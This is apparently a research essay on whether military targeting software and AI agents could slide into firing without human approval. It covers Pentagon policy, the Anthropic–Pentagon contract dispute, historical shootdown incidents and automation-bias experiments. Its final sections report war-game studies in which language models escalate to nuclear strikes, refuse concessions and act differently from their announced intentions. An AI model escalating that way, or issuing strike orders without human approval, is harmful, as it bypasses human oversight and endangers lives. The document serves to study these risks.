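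### Agents that order the shot

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal by using other software. An agent could in principle take over each task that people still do on MSS, from confirming a label to ordering a strike.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, has seven leading projects. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. It is unclear from the description whether a person would approve each strike, but the inclusion of decision support and the execution of attacks in the same project is the clearest official sign that the two could merge.

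The publicly known agents give advice. CSIS describes an example that Palantir published in March 2026, in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. The US company Scale AI has a more ambitious idea, which it calls "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan, test and execute multi-step actions. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall under the directive.

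An AI agent might confirm that there is a launcher in a wood, assign a missile battery to strike it and write the order. If a duty officer has to send the order, that officer is the only check left and reviews a plan that is already complete. If the agent is allowed to send the order itself to a remotely operated battery, no person has approved the attack. The camera, map, agent and missile would then together do what an autonomous weapon does, although none of them is one by itself.

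The difference between those two cases is a software permission. An outsider watching the missile launch could not tell which case it was. A battery with a human crew is an obstacle to autonomous engagement because someone still has to fire, but a crew that knows only the target's coordinates has little basis for refusing.

A large force of uncrewed weapons would remove that obstacle. Vincent (2026) reports, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that a Pentagon memo on 30 November 2026 set 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The reported text does not mention MSS or firing without approval. The Pentagon is therefore pursuing autonomy directly, through drones, while also making its targeting software more capable, and connecting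 the two would matter more than either alone.

### What Directive 3000.09 reviews

Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

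Senior reviewers check whether the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment, and whether the weapon will stay within its intended time and area, or stop or ask for instructions if it can't. The weapon must also have passed realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers review it separately. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

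The directive covers only weapon systems, so a detection model comes under review only once a developer puts it in a weapon that selects targets. Giving officers less time to approve a strike using MSS would not trigger a review, and it is uncertain whether giving an AI agent permission to send firing orders would trigger one. The review is therefore better suited to catching the reuse of models on drones than the gradual weakening of approval at a headquarters.

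The 2023 text is still the latest public version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of June 2026 required an update by 3 September and a review every year. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain it, so Congress may learn of one well before the public does. The Pentagon must also report to the committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

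The Senate committee's bill would write the review process into law and require systems to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses. However, the office that would have to test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's plans for agents depend on companies that sell language models, and one of them, Anthropic, refused the Pentagon's terms. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks. Anthropic loosened its usage terms for national security work but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

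In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon soon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers the dispute from January through the court's opinion.

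Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it considered today's frontier models too unreliable to power them, though Amodei said such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The company also refused to compromise on surveillance.

The Pentagon said it was worried about its supplier's reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, pointed out that Anthropic could change the model and its safeguards. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and he doubted that the software would keep working if the company disapproved. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Todd Blanche, speaking for the government, made a broader argument in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran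 conflict*. He wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

Both worries are reasonable. A general who has planned a campaign around a model can't have its maker decide midway which missions the model will support. But a promise not to interfere would not make the model better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws to blacklist Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the law concerns what a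 supplier does to its product, whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks. The June memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

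The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to let Claude fire weapons, since it may have objected mainly to a company setting any conditions. A model as large as Claude is also a poor fit for a cheap drone, and would be more useful as an agent at headquarters. But a contractual ban was one of the few firm limits on such an agent, and the Pentagon has made clear that it will not accept one from a supplier. The remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which it is rewriting.

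### Reasons to doubt the slide

Ukraine says that a person makes the final decision to engage and that it limits a system's autonomy according to how much harm an error could do. UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The lack of a policy and the tests in Crimea both leave the status of the ban on fully autonomous operation uncertain.

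Maven is stronger evidence that targeting software does not easily lead to autonomous engagement. The US military says people made the final decisions even in Iran, where its forces relied on Maven most heavily. No public source reports that the Maven Smart System ordered a strike by itself. If the shift to autonomous engagement happened easily, nine years of use should have produced at least one known case.

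This record is weaker evidence about agents, because detection models could mark a launcher but could not write an order. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, so the military has had about two years with language models in MSS. The strategy that promotes agents is less than a year old.

The evidence so far supports a limited version of the claim that targeting software can lead to autonomous engagement. Decision-support systems supply data and models for drones that may choose their own targets, and Avengers Labs does this openly. There is no publicly known case of targeting software itself gaining the power to fire.

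### What would show that the step had been taken

| Route | Observation that would settle it | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reused models and data | A drone with a model trained on Delta's data attacks something no person chose | The ministry describes missions that might allow it; no confirmed attack |
| Approval becomes a veto | Targeting software sends a firing order when nobody answers in time | None known for ground targets |
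| Lost link | Orders or settings let a drone choose new targets after losing contact | Reported for Russia's V2U; Ukraine reports tests of a drone that needs no link |
| Agents | An agent can issue a firing order without a person's confirmation | Known agents only advise |

The most useful record for settling these questions is a log of when a named person first saw the target, when that person approved the attack, and when the weapon fired. Speeches about keeping humans in control and photographs of drones would not settle any of them. If the approval is missing, or covers only an area, the machine selected the target. If the approval came two seconds after the target appeared, a person formally approved the attack but had almost no time to judge it. The Senate bill's record-keeping rule could produce part of such a log, but the bill would have to become law, and someone outside the Pentagon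 would have to see the log.

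## Incidents in which people acted on misread sensor data

Accident inquiries often reconstruct this kind of log, so they can be used to test Scharre's argument that a person who must approve each engagement is a "natural fail-safe" against repeated mistakes. The operator may still approve the first mistaken shot, and will hold back the second only if somebody notices that the first was wrong.

### The practice attack of 1979

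On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. UPI (2019) repeats the usual story that an officer put a war-game tape into the wrong machine. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion because NORAD could never reproduce the failure.

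The fullest official account is a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The officers on duty could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the procedure for a real one. Within about a minute they noticed that the display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, yet the radars that watched for such missiles were working normally and had detected none. The warning satellites had detected no launches either. Brown says the officers dismissed the attack as false in less than six minutes, without a conference call to the president.

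By then ten fighters had been ordered into the air, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert. According to another National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown was reassuring a president about a system he was responsible for, so his figure of six minutes may be too low. Even in his account, the correction depended on officers elsewhere who received data directly from the sensors and could compare it with NORAD's display.

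People without those data were less sceptical. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from phoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned from a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Those other systems did more to stop the alarm than Brzezinski's judgment did. Gates dates the incident to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980.

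In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put 2s in place of zeros in NORAD's routine messages, so the reported number of missiles changed from 000 to 002 and then to 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater investigated this alarm in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, along with a second one three days later, which occurred while NORAD was running the computers to find the fault. In *NORAD’s Missile Warning System*, GAO attributed the poor equipment to bad management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job.

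Starting bomber engines is a sensible precaution, but it can look like preparation for an attack. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to such an alert and set off a chain reaction, a US official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to President Carter about the 1979 alarm. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the same errors could have ended much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

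### Petrov's alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, watching data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The data indicated one US missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov explained his reasons in later interviews. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the satellite system had been rushed into service. The ground radars showed nothing, although they would have needed some minutes to detect missiles from the United States. He put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50 when he decided.

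The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, when Cold War tensions were high. Petrov thought that his colleagues, career soldiers trained to follow orders, might have reported an attack. But he could not launch anything himself, and his superiors could still have checked the radars. His case is less well documented than the 1979 alarm because much of the public account is his own recollection.

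### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai and flew towards it. The ship's equipment was mostly accurate, and its Aegis system tracked the aircraft correctly. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles on the orders of Captain William Rogers, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

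Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense inquiry, published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the inquiry's findings with what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

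The mistake developed over several minutes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the operations room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Rogers then received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter was heading for the ship. The forward gun jammed, and he turned the ship so sharply to use the other gun that loose objects flew across the operations room. Radar operators reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, but it was still climbing, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*. Fogarty's inquiry suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously read the data as signs of the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment".

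The crew tried to check by radio. Crowe said the airliner had ignored seven warnings, but its pilots could not receive the military distress frequency. The ship also sent four warnings on another frequency, which the pilots may not have been monitoring, according to a UN aviation agency inquiry reported by UPI (1988). Their silence was weak evidence, but Rogers could easily take it for hostility.

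A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, later said he had judged the plane to be no threat, but his judgment did not change what the Vincennes did. Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

Iran called the attack deliberate but did not openly attack US forces in response. About two weeks later, it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House blamed the "tragic accident" ultimately on that war, and the United States and Iran settled the legal case in 1996. The person in the loop had failed to prevent the shot, and the restraint came afterward from a government that had days to consider its reply.

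### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the plane as a missil​e that homes on radars, and that the plane appeared to be flying straight at the battery. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew knew less about the airspace than they should have.

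The software had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew's training had focused more on recognising threats than on recognising false alarms.

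Two days later an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Hawley's explanation, that the Army had come to trust automatic operation too much, fits both shootdowns.

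The F-16 incident is the closest of these cases to the pattern flash-war theorists describe, because one side's sensor triggered a warning on the other side, which then fired. The incident ended after one shot, largely because both sides belonged to the same force.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 just after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air-defence crews were expecting a US response. The authorities had left the airspace open to airliners.

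Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, so the direction it showed for targets was off by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran could therefore look like something approaching the city. The operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. He reported the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without permission. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

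A second missile followed about half a minute after the first. The operator could not have learned in that time that he had hit an airliner, so having a person authorise each shot did not prevent the second mistake. The Iranian account deserves caution, because the state was investigating itself and had denied responsibility for three days. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but blamed Iranian officials for recklessness and incompetence.

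The shootdown did not restart the exchange with the United States. The victims were on a civilian flight from Iran's own capital, and both governments had already signalled that they did not want a wider war.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti fighter launched three missiles.

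If that is right, a pilot made the same mistake three times. He was close enough to see the aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, and the time CENTCOM gave was just after seven in the morning in Kuwait. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry electronic identification systems. Why those systems failed, or why the pilot disregarded them, remains unexplained.

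Three Iranian pilots later said on state television that they had caused the confusion by attacking a US camp in Kuwait in two F-5 fighters, as Binnie (2026) reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. Such a raid would have given the Kuwaiti pilot a reason to expect hostile jets, but the Iranians had an obvious motive to claim credit.

In 1994, US fighter pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two American Black Hawk helicopters by sight and shot them down, killing 26 people. The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* mentions the case.

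The loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 shows how such an error might escalate. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It is still unclear whether anything hit the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

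In the meantime, the Pentagon had treated an Iranian missile as a likely cause, US officials told the Washington Post. *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident* (Pavithran, 2026) describes how Iran's Mehr news agency claimed that Iranian air defences had shot the plane down, then withdrew the report. A US commander looking for confirmation could have found it in that false claim, and if Washington had retaliated that night, it would have attacked Iran for an American mistake.

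### When a second look helps

| Case | Kill-chain stage of the error | Time available | Independent checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warning, 1979 | Find: an attack that did not exist | Under 6 minutes, by Brown's account | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Fighters launched; Soviet complaint |
| Petrov, 1983 | Find: launches that did not happen | A few minutes | Radars, with a delay | No military response |
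| Vincennes, 1988 | Fix: an airliner taken for a fighter | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Another ship's view, not used | 290 dead; no open military retaliation |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Fix: a plane taken for a missile | About 1 minute | Transponder and communications failed | 2 dead; the two allies kept fighting together |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Fix: wrong direction and identity | About 10 seconds | Command centre not reached | 176 dead; no new US-Iranian exchange |
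| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Fix: allies taken for enemies | Not public | Eyesight and electronic identification, unexplained failure | 3 aircraft lost; Kuwait acknowledged it |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | Not public, probably fix | Not public | Not public | 1 aircraft lost; Iran suspected at first |

Time seems to matter less than whether people have a separate source of information and a reason to consult it. The officers in 1979 had only slightly more time than Captain Rogers, but they were at peace, their radars contradicted the display, and they were used to alarms. According to a US background note in the National Security Archive, duty officers assessed dozens of Soviet test launches a year and quickly dismissed most of them. Rogers was in a gun battle, and the reports reaching him seemed to agree.

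A small calculation shows why agreement can mislead. To update the odds that an attack is real, an analyst multiplies them by how much more likely each new piece of evidence is in a real attack than in a false alarm. Petrov put the odds at even. If working radars would miss a real attack only 5 percent of the time and always show nothing when there is none, a blank screen after missiles should have come into view cuts the probability of an attack from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

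Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an officer on a ship thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. He hears that it is an F-14, is not answering the radio and is descending. If each report is five times as likely for an attacker as for an airliner, and all three are independent, the probability rises to 93 percent. But an airliner that cannot hear the warnings will also be silent, and an operator who has heard "F-14" may expect a descent and see one. If only the first report is real evidence, the probability is 36 percent.

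Targeting software that merges many sources into one picture could reduce this problem or make it worse. On the Vincennes, it could have compared successive altitudes and shown that the aircraft was climbing. But it could also hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that exposed the false attack in 1979. An officer who sees one marker labelled "hostile" needs to know whether five sensors support it or one sensor's error has been copied into five databases. Extra time helps only if somebody has a reason to check. The US military had years to correct its entry for the school in Minab and did not.

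### Why the record is a poor guide to the odds

None of the older cases involved modern machine learning, and no public evidence links AI to the two from 2026. The cases are good evidence of how people treat a display that appears certain, but they provide little evidence of how often an AI model would display the wrong information.

Near misses are also much harder to find than crashes. Petrov's alarm stayed secret until the 1990s. The National Security Archive has published details of another alert, on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote at the time that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence". A correct decision not to fire seldom leads to an inquiry, so nobody can work out what share of errors people catch.

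None of these incidents led to general war, but there were few of them, and most could not easily have done so. Friendly-fire victims have no reason to attack an ally, and a false alarm that ends before anyone fires gives the other side no reason to retaliate. The United States had at least five missile-warning errors between October 1979 and June 1980. Even if each had carried a 45 percent chance of war, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance that all five passed peacefully. The incidents also don't include the case that matters most for a flash war, in which a country mistakenly attacks a rival's forces during a crisis and the rival has weapons ready to respond within seconds.

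## Experiments with people, language models and war games

Experimenters can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, which accident records cannot show, by planting mistakes and counting how many people notice. They can also repeat the same crisis with different players. But the experiments are less realistic, since nobody taking part could kill anyone or lose a war.

### Advice from a machine

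*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In each of ten rounds, participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly correct or incorrect.

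Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. This understates how often they changed their answers when the adviser disagreed, because the adviser often agreed with them. If half the recommendations were correct, the adviser would have disagreed in half the rounds, regardless of how accurate the participants were. Assuming that nobody changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, participants changed their answers in about 46 percent of disagreements.

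In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found even more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

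When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their initial answers were right 72 percent and 65 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and 41 percent in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, but nobody told them after each round whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not learn that its advice was worthless. People in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and it makes sense to follow an adviser who is better at the task. The results are strong evidence that people defer to a machine of unknown quality, but much weaker evidence that they would keep deferring to one they had seen fail.

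Relying heavily on automation can also be the right choice. Perry World House gives the example of the US Navy telling F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer flies the launch more safely than they do.

Both experiments test advice to a person at the point where an analyst confirms or rejects a label, not a machine that acts by itself.

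### Training, time and explanations

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They changed their answers an estimated 25 percent of the time after advice from the AI, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. These estimates fit the forecast in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that automation bias will decline with experience. However, the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

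Skill at the task also seems to make people less likely to change their answers after AI advice. People who got every practice round right later did so 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every round wrong. Telling people that the AI had had "extensive testing and training", rather than that it was still being tested, raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. An army that wants crews to question their software may therefore benefit from training them to recognise aircraft as well as teaching them how AI works. The earlier comparison of West Point cadets with the public offers tentative support for this.

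The practice scores also weaken the case for using the general public as participants. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel do this kind of work and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from other adults. But their participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, even with no time limit. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A trained air-defence crew should have better reasons to trust its own answer, although it may also have spent months learning to trust the machine.

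These data don't separate the effect of time pressure from that of harder pictures. In the harder rounds, participants had seven seconds to answer instead of ten, and the pictures hid more of the aircraft. Together these changes made people 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice. Both time limits are shorter than the 20 seconds per target that one Israeli officer described in Gaza.

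Holbrook and colleagues let people look at the last picture for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed with them. The extra time helped little because the mark was gone and they had nothing else to check. This fits the pattern in the historical shootdowns.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people labelled targets together with a software agent. In one condition the agent reported what it "thinks" a target is, and in another it reported that it had "marked" the target and needed the person's consent. Distrust was highest when the agent only gave advice. The researchers suggest that advice prompts people to ask why, whereas they may accept a finished action at face value. If so, an officer may question software less when it has already prepared the strike than when it only suggests one. The agent never gave its reasons, and no result in this section shows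 whether explanations help.

Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar methods reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment about planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiments had to commit to an answer before they heard the robot, and this did not prevent overtrust.

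People in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, sound far more sceptical. Some received advice from a robot and others from a human. Many in the robot group questioned the robot's moral authority, and one wrote that it "only sees the end goal". Nobody in that group mentioned following its advice blindly.

This conflicts with the drone experiments less than it seems to, because the sceptics were describing their own reasoning, whereas Holbrook's team counted what people did. People may also trust a machine to remember a picture but not to decide how many deaths are acceptable. That is only partly reassuring, because an officer who would never ask software for moral advice can still bomb the wrong building after accepting the software's label for it.

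### War games with an automated weapon

A war game adds an opponent who can react. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) recommended examining how new operating concepts, as well as new systems, might lead to escalation. An operating concept is a plan for using forces, and it can include when a weapon may fire by itself. A missile battery in automatic mode fires at machine speed because people put it in that mode, so it is hard to blame either machine speed or human choice alone. They also called for games with more scenarios.

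*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) uses a war game centred on a weapon that goes wrong for reasons other than its speed.

In one experiment, 214 people with national security experience worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during an imagined crisis in 2026, in which a US carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

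In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They were told at random that it was accurate or inaccurate, and that its crew was well or poorly trained. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. China then tried either to escalate or to keep things as they were, and the teams planned a response.

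China's behaviour changed what the teams did. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect, which is worrying if it means that experts would set similar rules for a bad weapon and a good one. But the game was too small to rule out a substantial effect. With about 24 teams in each group, if half the teams in one group chose an action, the share in the other would have to differ by about 28 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

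A machine caused the deaths in this game, but people decided whether the crisis grew, based mainly on what the other government seemed to want. This resembles the accidental war at human speed that Scharre describes. However, the game's design guaranteed that people would control escalation, because the weapon could not fire again without the players and China had no automated weapon to fire back. Testing for a flash war would require running the same misfire twice, once with a pause for advisers to talk and once with automatic responses on both sides.

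### Language models as national leaders

Long before chatbots, the US military tried replacing human players in its war games with computer models. Earlier research cited by Lamparth and colleagues found that play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with language models. Each model ran all eight countries in an invented world for 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and no person could stop it.

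Researchers tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, ten times in each of three scenarios. None significantly reduced tensions during a game, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback used them in about 7 percent of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

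The researchers also scored every action, and the average depends heavily on the weights they chose. A nuclear strike counted for 60 points and posturing for 4, so one strike raised the score as much as 15 acts of posturing. The nuclear counts are easier to interpret. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts by having both play the same Taiwan Strait game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the humans on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models did not imitate the humans better. When the researchers added the president's priorities, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made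 no significant difference.

These results suggest that general staffs should not have used those models as stand-ins for officers. They are weak evidence about models released since, which may follow such instructions much better.

### How much the prompt matters

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 percent. In a separate test, they asked the model to write down ways to calm the situation before acting. That took fewer than 50 extra words and cut the score by 57 percent. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

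The model used nuclear weapons in about six out of ten games with the default settings, and in none with the calming prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

Their experiment is good evidence that the earlier results came partly from careless settings, but weaker evidence that the models are safe. If 50 words can make a model escalate much less, a different 50 might make it escalate more, and a staff officer under orders to find strike options is unlikely to choose the wording that reduces escalation. Tension still rose over the 14 days, though less steeply.

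*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than when they reason in English.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The available actions, about 30 in all, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

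In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in the disputed area. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it knew the game would end on a certain turn. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, usually by holding back, and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold in every one. The models could deliberate for as long as they liked, so the pressure came from having a last chance to act rather than from having to decide quickly. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

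Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. In one of those two, the model had planned strikes "strictly limited" to military targets. The opponent saw the attack but not that an accident had escalated it, so these games included a simple version of what flash-war theorists worry about, a malfunction that the other side misreads as intentional.

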